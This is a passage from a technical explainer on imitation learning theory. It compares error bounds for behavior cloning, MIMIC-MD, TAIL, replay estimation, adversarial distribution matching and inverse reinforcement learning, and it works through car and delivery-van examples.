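Each column describes the worst problem for that method, which differs between methods. Cloning does badly in the dead-end problems, and raw matching does badly in problems like the one with A and B. Training both and keeping the better policy doesn't solve this, according to Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues. They construct a problem in which a coin toss decides which of the two hard cases the learner faces, and both methods do worse on it than MIMIC-MD can.

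The comparison also assumes that the expert may follow a different policy at each step. If the expert follows one policy for the whole run, Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning applies instead. With two actions, there are $2^{10}$ deterministic policies on ten states, so the bound is of order $H \log(2^{10})/N$, or about 0.07 at 10,000 demonstrations, compared with MIMIC-MD's figure of 1. For a neural network that uses the same weights at every step, the $H^{3/2}$ rate therefore doesn't justify using a simulator. The justification has to come from situations like the car's, where important states are missing from a small set of recordings, or from experts that the network cannot represent.

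### What remains with perfect knowledge of the transitions

Knowing $P$ doesn't help if actions have no effect on the state. Suppose a run never leaves its starting state, and only the expert's action there earns a reward. Every policy then has the same state distribution. If the starting state is missing from the demonstrations, the learner has to guess, and it may miss the reward at all $H$ steps. Rajaraman and colleagues used this problem to show that a gap of order $|S|H/N$ is unavoidable. In the example with 10,000 demonstrations, that gap is 0.1, which is $\sqrt{H}$ times smaller than MIMIC-MD's guarantee. In 2020 they left open which of the two bounds could be improved.

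In a 2021 follow-up, Rajaraman and colleagues settled how the error depends on the horizon by showing that, for any learner, there is a problem on which an error of order $H^{3/2}/N$ remains. Three states are enough to prove this, but the reason is easier to see with four: Main, Fork, Left and Right. A run starts on Main. At each step it moves to Fork with probability $1/N$, whatever the driver does. At Fork the driver goes Left or Right, and the run stays on that side until the end. One side gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, but the learner does not know which. The expert may choose different sides depending on the step at which it reaches Fork.

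On average, the fork appears about once per step in the $N$ demonstrations, but at about 37% of the steps it does not appear at all. With $H = 100$, the learner therefore has about 37 steps at which it knows where both exits lead but not which one the expert would take. The best it can do is send the right share of its runs each way. It can estimate how often the expert goes Left from the recorded forks, but only imprecisely. If the expert's choices look like coin tosses, the expert goes Left at 18 or 19 of the 37 steps without a recorded fork, give or take about 3.

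That uncertainty grows with $\sqrt{H}$. Each fork the learner misjudges comes up with probability $1/N$ and affects the rest of the run, which is of order $H$ steps. Multiplying the three gives $H^{3/2}/N$. If the horizon becomes four times as long, the likely error in the count doubles and each mistake lasts four times as long, so the loss is eight times as large. The error may also favor the learner, sending more of its runs to the rewarded side than the expert's, but the learner can't ensure this without knowing the reward.

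The dependence on the number of states is less clear. The proved lower bounds, $|S|H/N$ and $H^{3/2}/N$, are both smaller than MIMIC-MD's guarantee of $|S|H^{3/2}/N$.

### If the expert is optimal, or partly random

In the fork problem, the expert sometimes chooses the side without a reward. An optimal expert would always choose the rewarded side, so a learner designed for optimal experts could take the expert's choice at a single recorded fork and repeat it at all the other steps. Rajaraman and colleagues' 2021 follow-up includes an algorithm, MIMIC-MIXTURE, for experts that are optimal under the true reward. For any problem with three states and a reward only at the last step, its gap is of order $1/N$, whatever the horizon. If the expert may be suboptimal, no learner can guarantee a gap better than order $\sqrt{H}/N$ on such problems.

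The assumption does not help a learner that lacks the transitions, because knowing that the expert goes to the best states is useful only if the learner can tell which actions lead there. In the dead-end problems from the previous section, the expert already collects the largest possible reward, yet the learner's gap is still of order $|S|H^2/N$.

With more states and rewards throughout the run, a learner would have to match the expert's frequencies in all the states at once. It appears to be an open question whether an optimal expert makes that possible with an error linear in the horizon. Two 2025 papers that compare imitation methods, *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* and the one by Li and colleagues, still list $H^{3/2}$ as the rate when the states fit in a table. Assuming an optimal expert is also a strong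 assumption for humans, since few drivers are optimal under any reward an engineer could write down.

MIMIC-MD assumes that one recording of a state is enough to know what the expert does there, which fails if the expert acts partly at random. If the expert brakes 70% of the time and swerves 30% of the time, one recording shows only one of the two actions, and the learner can no longer compute how often the expert's runs stay in covered states. For such experts, the best guarantee that Rajaraman and colleagues give with known transitions is the one for cloning, of order $|S|H^2\log(N)/N$. Their lower bound is still $|S|H/N$, so they do not show whether knowing the transitions helps.

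That guarantee for cloning is an average over the sets of demonstrations the learner might have received. In some sets the expert happens to brake more often than usual, in others less often, and the resulting gains and losses cancel out in the average. They don't cancel out for a single set, which is why Foster and colleagues find a larger error, of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, for experts that act at random.

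In some applications, the learner should match the spread of the expert's total rewards as well as the average, for instance to copy how much risk the expert takes. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) presents RS-KT, a method that uses known transitions to do this with far fewer demonstrations than a copying method with the same aim.

### TAIL: the same estimate with less memory

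MIMIC-MD was hard to compute at first. The probability of a run depends on the product of the learner's action probabilities at each step, so the method has to minimize a polynomial of degree $H$, and no known algorithm does this efficiently in general. The 2021 follow-up rewrote the problem as a linear program, which a computer can solve in reasonable time. But the memory the program needs grows with the square of $|S| \times |A| \times H$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions.

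Xu, Li and Yu (2021), in *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*, found that MIMIC-MD ran out of memory on a machine with 128 gigabytes once the horizon reached 100. Their alternative, TAIL (transition-aware adversarial imitation learning), uses the idea behind MIMIC-MD to better estimate the expert's full occupancy measure, which the learner then tries to match. The estimate has two parts. For runs that stay in covered states, the expert's actions are known, so TAIL computes the probabilities of those runs exactly from $P$. For runs that leave covered states, it uses their shares in the second half of the data. TAIL then searches for a policy that matches the combined estimate by alternately updating a score for each state-action pair and a policy that does well on that score.

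Unlike MIMIC-MD, TAIL does not force the policy to copy the recorded actions. The better estimate alone gives the same rate, $|S|H^{3/2}/N$ up to logarithmic factors, and TAIL's memory use grows only with $|S| \times |A| \times H$.

Xu and colleagues tested TAIL, behavior cloning and three older matching methods, including Abbeel and Ng's, on two small problems. In the first, Standard Imitation, the state never changes and only the expert's action earns a reward. The gap of the older matching methods fell roughly with $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of demonstrations, so a gap ten times smaller took a hundred times as many demonstrations. TAIL and cloning improved much faster. Every policy visits the same states here, so predicting where actions lead doesn't help, and chance imbalances in the demonstrations can only mislead the learner.

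The other problem, Reset Cliff, is a version of the dead-end problem. Cloning's gap grew with the square of the horizon. The matching methods avoided this growth, and the older ones improved about as fast with extra data as TAIL did. Xu and colleagues explain that raw matching works so well here because any action other than the expert's leads to the dead end. If the recordings show a good state at step 50, a learner can reach it only by taking the expert's action at all 49 earlier steps. Matching the later states therefore forces the learner to take the expert's action earlier, even in states that the recordings miss.

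These results help explain why researchers often find that conventional matching works better than cloning, even though in theory it needs more demonstrations to get the gap below one step. Xu and colleagues argue that the two worst-case bounds come from different problems, and that popular robot simulations resemble Reset Cliff because a simulated robot that falls over earns no further reward. Their experiments show the first point on two very small problems, but they did not measure the resemblance to robot simulations.

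### When the states do not fit in a table

When a problem has few enough states to list in a table, the learner knows the expert's action in the recorded states and no others. A robot's joint angles almost never repeat exactly, so the learner has to decide in which new states it can rely on its prediction of the expert's action.

*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies this for experts that follow a linear rule. A vector of $d$ numbers describes each state-action pair, and the expert chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of these numbers. The learner must predict the expert's actions and return a *confidence set*, a region of states where its predictions are certain to be right. It can then simulate the expert inside that region, as MIMIC-MD does in covered states.

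Being certain of the expert's action takes more data than usually predicting it correctly. An ordinary linear classifier makes errors on a share of states of order $d/N$. For two actions and evenly spread states, the region where the learner cannot be certain has a share of order $d^{3/2}/N$, and no method can shrink it by more than a logarithmic factor. If the same holds more generally, as Rajaraman, Han and colleagues conjecture, and the reward is also linear in the $d$ numbers, the imitation gap is of order $H^{3/2}d^{5/4}/N$. Cloning's gap is of order $H^2 d/N$, so knowing the transitions helps when the horizon is longer than about $\sqrt{d}$. Here too, cloning does better if the expert uses the same weights at every step, since its gap is then of order $Hd/N$, which is smaller than either.

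### Replaying the expert in a simulator

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues turned the idea into *replay estimation*, a method that works with a simulator and neural networks. In the simplest version, the learner starts a run in the simulator, takes the recorded expert action in every state that has one, and stops when it reaches a state that doesn't. It repeats this many times. The new runs are consistent with the expert's recorded actions, but they average out random variation in the original sample. In the problem with A and B, thousands of replayed runs would show a nearly even split, so the learner would have no reason to depart from the expert's action.

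For neural networks, the full procedure is:

1. Split the demonstrations in two, and train a behavior cloning policy on the first half.
2. Give every state a score between 0 and 1 for how well the cloned policy is likely to know the expert's action there.
3. Run the cloned policy in the simulator many times. Weight each step of each run by the product of the scores up to that step.
4. Add the second half of the demonstrations, with each step weighted by one minus the same product.
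5. Train a policy to match the combined estimate.

The scores are multiplied because a simulated step is trustworthy only if the run reached it in the way the expert would have. With a score of 0.99 at every step, the weight falls to 0.37 after 100 steps and is almost zero after 1,000. In their experiments, Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues used the average uncertainty so far instead of the product, which is numerically more stable but departs from the theory.

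Under certain conditions, the gap of replay estimation depends on those of the two simpler methods in a neat way. If $G_{\text{copy}}$ and $G_{\text{match}}$ are the guarantees for cloning and raw matching, the guarantee for replay estimation is of order

$$G_{\text{match}} \sqrt{\frac{G_{\text{copy}}}{H}}.$$

With the figures for 10,000 demonstrations in the table of rates, this is $3.2 \times \sqrt{10/100}$, or about 1, the same as for MIMIC-MD. Replaying improves on raw matching whenever cloning loses less than the whole run.

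The conditions are demanding. The learner must recover the parameters of the expert's policy, which predicting the expert's actions correctly does not guarantee. If all the recorded states lie along a single direction, for example, a linear classifier can get every action right without learning anything about the weights for the other directions. The expert must also rarely be close to undecided between two actions. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the problem of proving a similar result that requires only good predictions.

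They tested the method on simulated robots, including a walker and a hopper, with runs of about 1,000 steps, at most 20 demonstrations and 100 replayed runs. For raw matching, they used a strengthened form of GAIL, a widely used method that trains a policy against a classifier. They tried several measures of uncertainty for the scores in step 2. The most successful was the largest disagreement between any two of several cloning networks trained from different random starting weights.

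With twelve demonstrations of the walker, replay estimation nearly matched the expert, while raw matching made little progress. This was somewhat surprising because the simulation was almost deterministic and, in theory, replaying should help by averaging out chance. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues think the random starting positions provided enough variation. Replay estimation also beat raw matching when they added noise to every step. When they instead added a tiny amount of noise to the robot's initial velocity, both matching methods beat cloning.

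Replay estimation's lead over raw matching in the noisy tasks was smaller than first reported. After publication, the researchers tuned the baseline further and fixed bugs in their own code, which raised the scores of raw matching and lowered those of replay estimation. Replay estimation stayed clearly ahead. It still needs tuning by hand, because someone has to decide how much disagreement between the cloning networks is too much.

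## Why does a learner with a simulator still need something like a reward?

A simulator can show that driving straight on Verge puts the car in Ditch and that steering returns it to Road. To plan, a program also needs a number to maximize or minimize, because otherwise it can't rank the outcomes. In reinforcement learning that number is the total reward. An imitation learner has to construct a substitute from the demonstrations.

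Knowing the reward without the transitions is not enough either. Viano and colleagues proved this with two-step problems in which the learner knows the reward exactly and can question the expert. The learner knows which second state is worth reaching, but it must find out separately for each starting state which first action leads there. With 1,000 states, reducing the imitation gap to 0.01 takes on the order of 100,000 runs.

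### One distance for all rewards

Each visit to a state-action pair adds a fixed reward, so expected total reward is linear in the occupancy measure. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly therefore has no imitation gap under any reward function. With limited recordings the match is only approximate, so it matters how much a given mismatch can reduce the learner's expected total reward.

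Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. At each step, the visit probabilities of either policy add up to 1. If the expert visits some pairs more often than the learner, it must visit others less often by the same total amount. The worst reward for the learner pays 1 wherever the expert goes more often and 0 everywhere else. The learner then loses exactly the expert's excess, which is half of the total difference:

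$$\max_{0 \le r \le 1} \bigl[ J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) \bigr] = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{1}{2} \sum_{s,a} \bigl| d_h^{\pi_E}(s,a) - d_h^{\pi}(s,a) \bigr|.$$

The left side is a search over rewards, and the right side is a distance between occupancy measures that doesn't involve a reward. The true reward is among those searched, so the imitation gap is at most this distance. For any policy that does not match the expert, the gap equals the distance under some reward, so a learner that knows nothing about the reward cannot guarantee a smaller gap.

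A car that drives straight everywhere is at a distance of about 4.8 from the expert. The reward that produces this maximum gap gives 1 for driving straight on Road and for steering on Verge. Under the true reward, which gives nothing on Verge, the gap is 4.7.

### A game between a policy and a score

The equation turns distribution matching into a game. The learner picks a policy, and a second player picks the reward that makes the policy look worst compared with the recordings:

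$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} \bigl[ \tilde J_r(\pi_E) - J_r(\pi) \bigr],$$

where $\tilde J_r(\pi_E)$ is an estimate of the expert's total under $r$. The simplest estimate is the average total of the recorded runs.

With five clean recordings of the car, the game could go like this. The learner starts by driving straight everywhere. The second player answers with a score of 0 in Ditch and 1 everywhere else, which gives the recordings 100 points and the learner 95.3. The learner then switches to one of the best policies under that score, steering at every step, since steering on Road does no harm. The second player responds by giving 1 point for driving straight on Road and 0 for everything else. The recordings still get 100 points, but the learner gets none. Its best reply is to drive straight on Road and steer on Verge to get back to Road, where it can score again. This is the expert's policy,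 and the learner and the recordings now differ by at most 0.1 under any score between 0 and 1.

The score that penalized Ditch and the one that replaced it were both learned rewards. Each was only a score on which the current policy did worse than the recordings. Neither is the true reward, which is positive for any action on Road.

Scores also make the matching problem easier to solve. The distance depends on all the visits at once, so it gives little direct guidance about which action to change. Once the second player has chosen the scores, each step has its own score and the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Many existing methods for such problems need only a simulator.

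Most games take more than three rounds. If the learner always jumps to the best policy for the latest score, it may keep switching policies as the score changes. Swamy and colleagues avoid this by having one player change its choice gradually while the other looks for a best reply. When the learner is the one replying, they smooth its reply with some randomness. If the replying player can always find such a reply, the number of rounds needed grows at most polynomially with the horizon, the required accuracy and the logarithms of the numbers of states and actions.

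The choice of allowed scores determines what the learner matches. If any score between 0 and 1 is allowed, the game is the same as the raw matching in the previous section. *On Imitation in Mean-field Games* (2023) uses scores between −1 and 1, which doubles the distance. A narrower set can miss important differences. If the second player could only score visits to Verge, it could hardly distinguish a car that always drives straight from the expert, since both visit Verge about 0.1 times per run. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes the measure of difference as the main design choice in this kind of imitation. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) explains that GAIL, for example, uses a smoother measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

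A narrow set of candidate rewards is an advantage if it is sure to include the true reward, because the learner then has fewer differences from the expert to worry about. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies one-step problems in which a question may have many correct answers and each demonstration shows one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate rewards, each of which marks every answer right or wrong, and each starts with a weight of 1. For each possible answer, the learner adds up the weights of the candidates that mark it right, and it gives the answer with the highest total. It then sees the expert's answer and discards every candidate that marks that answer wrong. It doubles the weight of each remaining candidate that marks the learner's own answer wrong.

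The total weight never rises above 1,000, because the learner always chooses the answer with the most weight. The true reward's weight doubles with each wrong answer, so a tenth mistake would bring it to 1,024, more than the total can be. The learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes, although nobody tells it whether an answer was right. The same limit applies to every candidate that agrees with all the demonstrations, so the learner never has to work out which one is true.

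### Rewards or long-term values

Instead of comparing rewards at each step, a learner can compare $Q$ values, which include the consequences of an action for the rest of the run. The *performance difference lemma* connects the two. It rests on the same comparison as DAgger's bound, in which the expert takes over from the learner one step later each time. Adding up the exact cost of each delay, from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner, gives

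$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi} \bigl[ Q_h^{\pi_E}(s, \pi_E) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s, \pi) \bigr].$$

Here $s \sim \pi$ means an average over the states that the learner reaches at step $h$, and $Q_h(s,\pi)$ is the average $Q$ value of the actions that $\pi$ takes in $s$. If the expert goes first and the learner takes over, the same argument gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_E} \bigl[ Q_h^{\pi}(s, \pi_E) - Q_h^{\pi}(s, \pi) \bigr].$$

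Both versions give the right answer for the learner that always drives straight. The learner reaches Verge about 0.094 times per run, and driving straight there loses about 50 steps' worth of reward if the expert would otherwise drive from then on. The expert reaches Verge about 0.099 times per run, and steering there gains about 47 steps' worth if the learner drives the rest of the way. Multiplying visits by reward per visit gives about 4.7 steps' worth of reward per run in both cases.

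The learner knows neither set of $Q$ values, so the second player again chooses the worst ones from a set of candidates. Swamy and colleagues use this to sort imitation methods into three classes:

| What the learner matches | Largest difference per step | Simulator | Questions to the expert | Imitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 1 | yes | no | $\varepsilon H$ |
| Off-policy $Q$ values (expert's states) | $H$ | no | no | $\varepsilon H^2$ |
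| On-policy $Q$ values (learner's states) | $\mu$ | yes | yes | $\varepsilon \mu H$ |

The bounds in this table leave out constants. Here $\varepsilon$ is the mismatch that remains per step, as a fraction of the largest possible difference, so each bound is $\varepsilon$ times that difference times the number of steps. This $\varepsilon$ is not the fraction of wrong actions, and the same value may be much harder to reach in one row than in another. Recoverability, $\mu$, must hold here for every reward the second player may consider, because the learner does not know which one is true.

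GAIL and the method of Abbeel and Ng match rewards. Behavior cloning belongs in the second row and DAgger in the third. A learner can match on-policy $Q$ values without copying the expert's actions. In a toy drone task that Swamy and colleagues built, the expert passed trees sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. DAgger learned the average of the two and flew into a tree. A variant that scored swerving in either direction as good got through the forest.

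### What the recordings cannot show

The second version of the lemma compares the actions that the expert and the learner choose in the recorded states, so it leaves out any difference in which states the two policies visit. A score that penalizes Ditch shows no difference between them, because Ditch does not appear in any recording. In a simulator, a car that always drives straight spends 4.7 steps per run in Ditch, so the same score distinguishes it from the expert.

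Over 100 steps, the CLIFF learner that steps off the edge at the start of one run in ten has an error rate of only 0.001 per step in the recorded states. In the simulator, it spends a tenth of all its steps at the bottom, so the mismatch is about 0.1 per step, a hundred times larger. The loss is 10 steps' worth of reward either way. A method that matches rewards multiplies 0.1 by the horizon to get this loss, while a method that uses only recorded states multiplies 0.001 by the horizon squared.

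The bound for matching rewards is therefore linear partly because of where the learner measures its error. A policy that errs 1% of the time at every step and never recovers loses about 37 of 100 steps. Measured in a simulator, its mismatch would be 0.37 per step, and $\varepsilon H$ is again 37. To bring the mismatch down to 0.01, the policy could err only about once in 5,000 steps, and half as often if the horizon doubled. Swamy and colleagues note that in unforgiving tasks, neither a simulator nor querying the expert guarantees that a small error rate leads to a small loss. But a simulator does let the learner see the loss during training and correct for it.

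Matching rewards can also require a much harder search. Suppose every action leads to a new state, as in a branching tree. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and the learner may have to compare all of them. A learner that works from the expert's states only has to compare two actions at each step.

### Does the learner have to recover a reward?

MIMIC-MD returns only a policy. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, write MIMIC-MD as a linear program whose unknowns are the visit probabilities. The constraints make the probability of being in each state equal to the probability of arriving there from the step before, and they rule out actions that contradict the expert's where those are known. Among the probabilities that satisfy these constraints, the program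 finds those closest to its estimate from the recordings. Dividing the probability of a state-action pair by the probability of the state then gives the policy. No reward appears in the program, although one could be obtained from its solution using the equation between distances and rewards.

Rajaraman and colleagues also show that, instead of knowing the reward, a learner has to be able to estimate how much reward the expert would collect under a given reward function, using the demonstrations and the transitions. When the transitions are known, a good solution to this estimation task gives a solution to imitation, and vice versa.

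A learner that imitates the expert well enough can estimate the expert's total under a given reward $r$ by computing its own. The imitation guarantee for $r$ keeps the learner's total from falling far below the expert's. If the guarantee also covers $1-r$, the learner's total can't be far above the expert's either, because any advantage under $r$ becomes an equal loss under $1-r$.

Conversely, suppose the learner can estimate the expert's total to within 1 step for all the rewards in question at once. It then plays the game with these estimates. The expert's own policy would fall short of the estimates by at most 1, so the learner's best choice does too. The estimates themselves may be off by up to 1, so the imitation gap is at most 2.

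The two tasks are not quite equally hard, because the first direction gives an estimate for one reward at a time, while the second needs estimates that hold for all rewards at once. Still, the result explains why MIMIC-MD's better estimates lead directly to better imitation.

Rajaraman and colleagues suggest that demonstrations from a good expert can be more useful than rewards. When the transitions are unknown, reinforcement learning has a worst-case error of order $\sqrt{H^3|S||A|/N}$ after $N$ runs with rewards, compared with $|S|H^2/N$ for imitation with $N$ demonstrations. For ten states, two actions and 100 steps, reducing the error to one step takes on the order of 20 million runs with rewards or 100,000 demonstrations. The comparison ignores that a demonstration is usually much harder to obtain than a simulated run.

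Some methods for larger problems also do without a separately trained reward. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2024) describes each state by a list of numbers, called features, and has the learner predict each feature's total over a run. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weights have a limited overall size, the worst reward can be computed directly, because its weights are proportional to the expert's feature totals minus the learner's.

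For the car, the features could record whether it is on Road, on Verge or in Ditch. The recordings total 100, 0 and 0, and a car that always drives straight totals 95.2, 0.1 and 4.7. Subtracting the second set from the first gives weights of 4.8, −0.1 and −4.7, so the method penalizes Ditch without training a second player. It then adjusts the policy to reduce the difference and repeats the subtraction. On ten simulated control tasks with one demonstration each, it scored 16% higher on average than the methods Jain and colleagues compared it with, although it had access only to the expert's states and not its actions. The features must still be able to express what matters about the task, and Jain and colleagues could check this only by experiment.

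OVI, an algorithm by Viano and colleagues, matches on-policy $Q$ values and queries the expert in the states the learner reaches, without trying to match the expert's occupancy measure. In an artificial problem with a huge number of equally good policies, its imitation gap shrank much faster than DAgger's, while the difference between its runs and the expert's stayed the same. Matching the occupancy measure is therefore sufficient for a zero gap but not necessary. But a learner that cannot query the expert and knows nothing about the reward cannot tell which differences are harmless.

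These methods all use a criterion that covers the whole run. It can be a reward, a set of $Q$ values or a distance between visit frequencies, so the learner may never write down a reward.

### The same average with a different risk

Even a perfect match of occupancy measures guarantees only that the learner's expected total reward equals the expert's. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* gives a three-step example. At the second step, the run earns 1 or 0 at random. At the third, the expert can choose either reward and always picks the one it did not get at the second step, so its total is exactly 1 in every run.

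A learner that looks only at the present state cannot do this, because the third state is the same whatever happened before. If it chooses 1 with probability one half, its occupancy measure equals the expert's and its average total is 1, but a quarter of its runs earn 0 and a quarter earn 2. The rewards used so far cannot reveal this difference because they score each step separately. A risk-averse investor or driver might consider the two policies very different.

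The paper's remedy is to let the policy also depend on the reward collected so far. In simulations with experts that used memory, ordinary behavior cloning and MIMIC-MD stopped improving as the data grew. With 10,000 demonstrations, the average distance between the learner's distribution of total reward and the expert's was 0.068 for both methods, compared with 0.005 for a version of cloning that tracks past rewards. When the expert used only the current state, ordinary cloning did best.

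Tracking past rewards requires knowing them, and both of the paper's practical algorithms take the true reward as input. The paper proves that a moderate number of demonstrations is enough when the reward is hidden but the transitions are known, but it has no efficient algorithm for finding the policy in that case.

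## How does inverse reinforcement learning find a reward, and is it the expert's own?

The learned scores in the car game only had to show how the learner differed from the expert. Inverse reinforcement learning began with a more ambitious aim. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) asked how to use an expert's behavior alone to work out which reward the expert is maximizing. The answer could help a machine learn the same skill, or show what an animal or a person is trying to achieve.

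### Many rewards explain the same driver

Suppose the expert's policy is fully known and optimal, and the reward depends only on the state. A reward then explains the expert if the expert could never gain by choosing a different action $a$ for one step:

$$\sum_{s'} \bigl[ P_h(s' \mid s, \pi_E(s)) - P_h(s' \mid s, a) \bigr]\, V_{h+1}^{\pi_E}(s') \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } h, s, a.$$

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives a version of this condition for runs without a fixed end. This version uses the transition operator twice, first to predict where each action leads and then to compute the value $V$ of ending up there.

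In the car problem, the condition rules out very little. Both actions have the same effect on Road, so the driver's choice there reveals nothing. On Verge, the condition requires only that Road be worth at least as much as Ditch over the rest of the run. All four of these rewards meet it:

| Reward per step | Road | Verge | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing matters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
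| Anywhere but Ditch | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Verge is good | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last reward fits because a driver who likes Verge must return to Road to have any chance of slipping onto Verge again. The zero reward fits any behavior because it makes every policy optimal.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a rule for choosing among the solutions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes how Ng and Russell used a linear program to find the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. With rewards between 0 and 1, "anywhere but Ditch" gives the widest margin for the car. That reward is right about Road and Ditch but wrong about Verge. Rewarding Verge makes Road slightly more valuable, because Road sometimes leads there.

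### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng avoid the choice by trying to match the expert's performance instead of recovering the expert's reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where each feature lies between 0 and 1 and the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1. Let $F(\pi)$ be the list of expected feature totals over a run, which they call *feature expectations*. The expected total reward is then $w \cdot F(\pi)$. If the learner's list is within distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, the imitation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ for every allowed $w$.

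Their algorithm looks for such a policy as follows:

1. Average the feature totals of the recorded runs. This step does not use the transitions.
2. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature totals from $P$, or estimate them in a simulator.
3. Choose weights that put the expert ahead of the policies found so far.
4. Use $P$ to find the best policy for those weights.
5. Compute the new policy's feature totals, again from $P$, and go back to step 3 until the expert's lead is at most $\varepsilon$.
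6. Mix the policies to get as close as possible to the expert's totals. The learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run and keeps it until the end.

Step 4 requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round, which can take a great deal of computation (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*).

Consider a delivery van whose runs last ten steps. One feature counts the steps on which the van is on time, and the other counts the steps on which it keeps a safe distance. Only three runs are possible:

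| Run | On time | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
| Careful | 2 | 10 |
| Erratic | 2 | 2 |

The expert's eight recordings contain four Fast runs, three Careful ones and one Erratic one, so they average 6 steps on time and 5 at a safe distance.

The learner happens to start with Erratic. In the *projection* version of the algorithm, the weights are the expert's totals minus the learner's, $(6,5) - (2,2) = (4,3)$. Under these weights, Fast scores $4 \times 10 + 3 \times 2 = 46$, Careful scores 38 and Erratic scores 14, so step 4 returns Fast. An equal mix of Erratic and Fast has totals $(6,2)$, the closest any mix of the two can get to the expert's, which reduces the distance from 5 to 3.

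The next weights are $(6,5) - (6,2) = (0,3)$, so only safety counts and the best policy is Careful. Combining 30% Careful with 70% of the earlier mix gives $(4.8, 4.4)$, about 1.3 from the expert's totals. Further rounds approach those totals, and matching them exactly requires 50% Fast, 37.5% Careful and 12.5% Erratic.

In the *max-margin* version, the learner compares the expert with every mix of the policies found so far, instead of keeping only the latest mix. It would stop once it had all three policies, because a mix of them can reproduce the expert's totals. Abbeel and Ng found that projection converged slightly faster than max-margin on the grid problem.

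The weights changed from $(4,3)$ to $(0,3)$ as the algorithm ran, and neither pair is the expert's reward. No weights except zero make this expert optimal, because an equal mix of Fast and Careful is on time just as often and safe more often. The algorithm still matches the expert's performance under any weights.

The formal guarantees use a *discount factor* $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies each step's reward by $\gamma$ once more than the step before. A run can then go on forever, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of the horizon. Let $\alpha$ be the permitted gap as a fraction of the largest possible total. The number of rounds is at most of order $(d/\alpha^2)\log(d/\alpha)$, and with probability $1-\delta$ it is enough to have

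$$N \ge \frac{2d}{\alpha^2} \log \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

demonstrations. With 64 features, a gap of one tenth and 95% confidence, this comes to about 100,000 demonstrations, and the proof allows about 56,000 rounds. These figures are very pessimistic. On the 128-by-128 grid, which had 64 features, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert, far fewer than the copying methods needed. In a driving simulator, Abbeel and Ng used 30 rounds and two minutes of recorded driving to imitate each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible.

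### Doing better than the expert

A learner that matches a poor expert's feature totals will perform just as poorly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this ceiling by assuming that someone knows which features are good. They make every weight nonnegative, with the weights adding up to 1, and look for the mix of policies that beats the expert by as much as possible under the worst such weights:

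$$v^* = \max_{\text{mixes}} \; \min_{w} \; w \cdot \bigl[ F(\text{mix}) - F(\pi_E) \bigr].$$

The value $v^*$ is never negative, because for any weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. It is positive when some mix of policies beats the expert on every feature. For the van, a mix of 56.25% Fast and 43.75% Careful averages 6.5 steps on time and 5.5 at a safe distance. Both averages are half a step better than the expert's, so $v^* = 0.5$. The learner has dropped the Erratic runs, although nobody marked them as mistakes.

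To find this mix, Syed and Schapire use *multiplicative weights*. All features start with the same weight. In each round, the learner uses $P$ to find the best policy for the current weights and to compute that policy's feature totals. It then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor, which is smaller the more the policy outscores the expert on that feature. If the van's learner picks Fast, it leads by 4 on punctuality and trails by 3 on safety, so safety gains relative weight and Careful soon becomes the better choice. To follow the final policy, the learner picks one of the rounds at random and uses that round's policy.

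The number of rounds grows only with $\log d$, so going from 64 features to 128 raises it by one sixth, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound more than doubles. The bound on demonstrations is also lower, at about 14,000 in the example with 64 features, but Syed and Schapire believe that this part of their analysis applies to the older algorithm too.

They compared the two methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection method reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while the new method kept the speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash. The new method drove at medium speed without collisions. It did exactly the same with no expert, so its improvement over this expert came from what the designers knew about the features rather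 than from the demonstrations.

If a feature's sign is wrong, the learner will push that feature in the wrong direction. For features of unknown sign, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes $v^*$ zero, and the method goes back to imitating the expert.

### Experts who make mistakes

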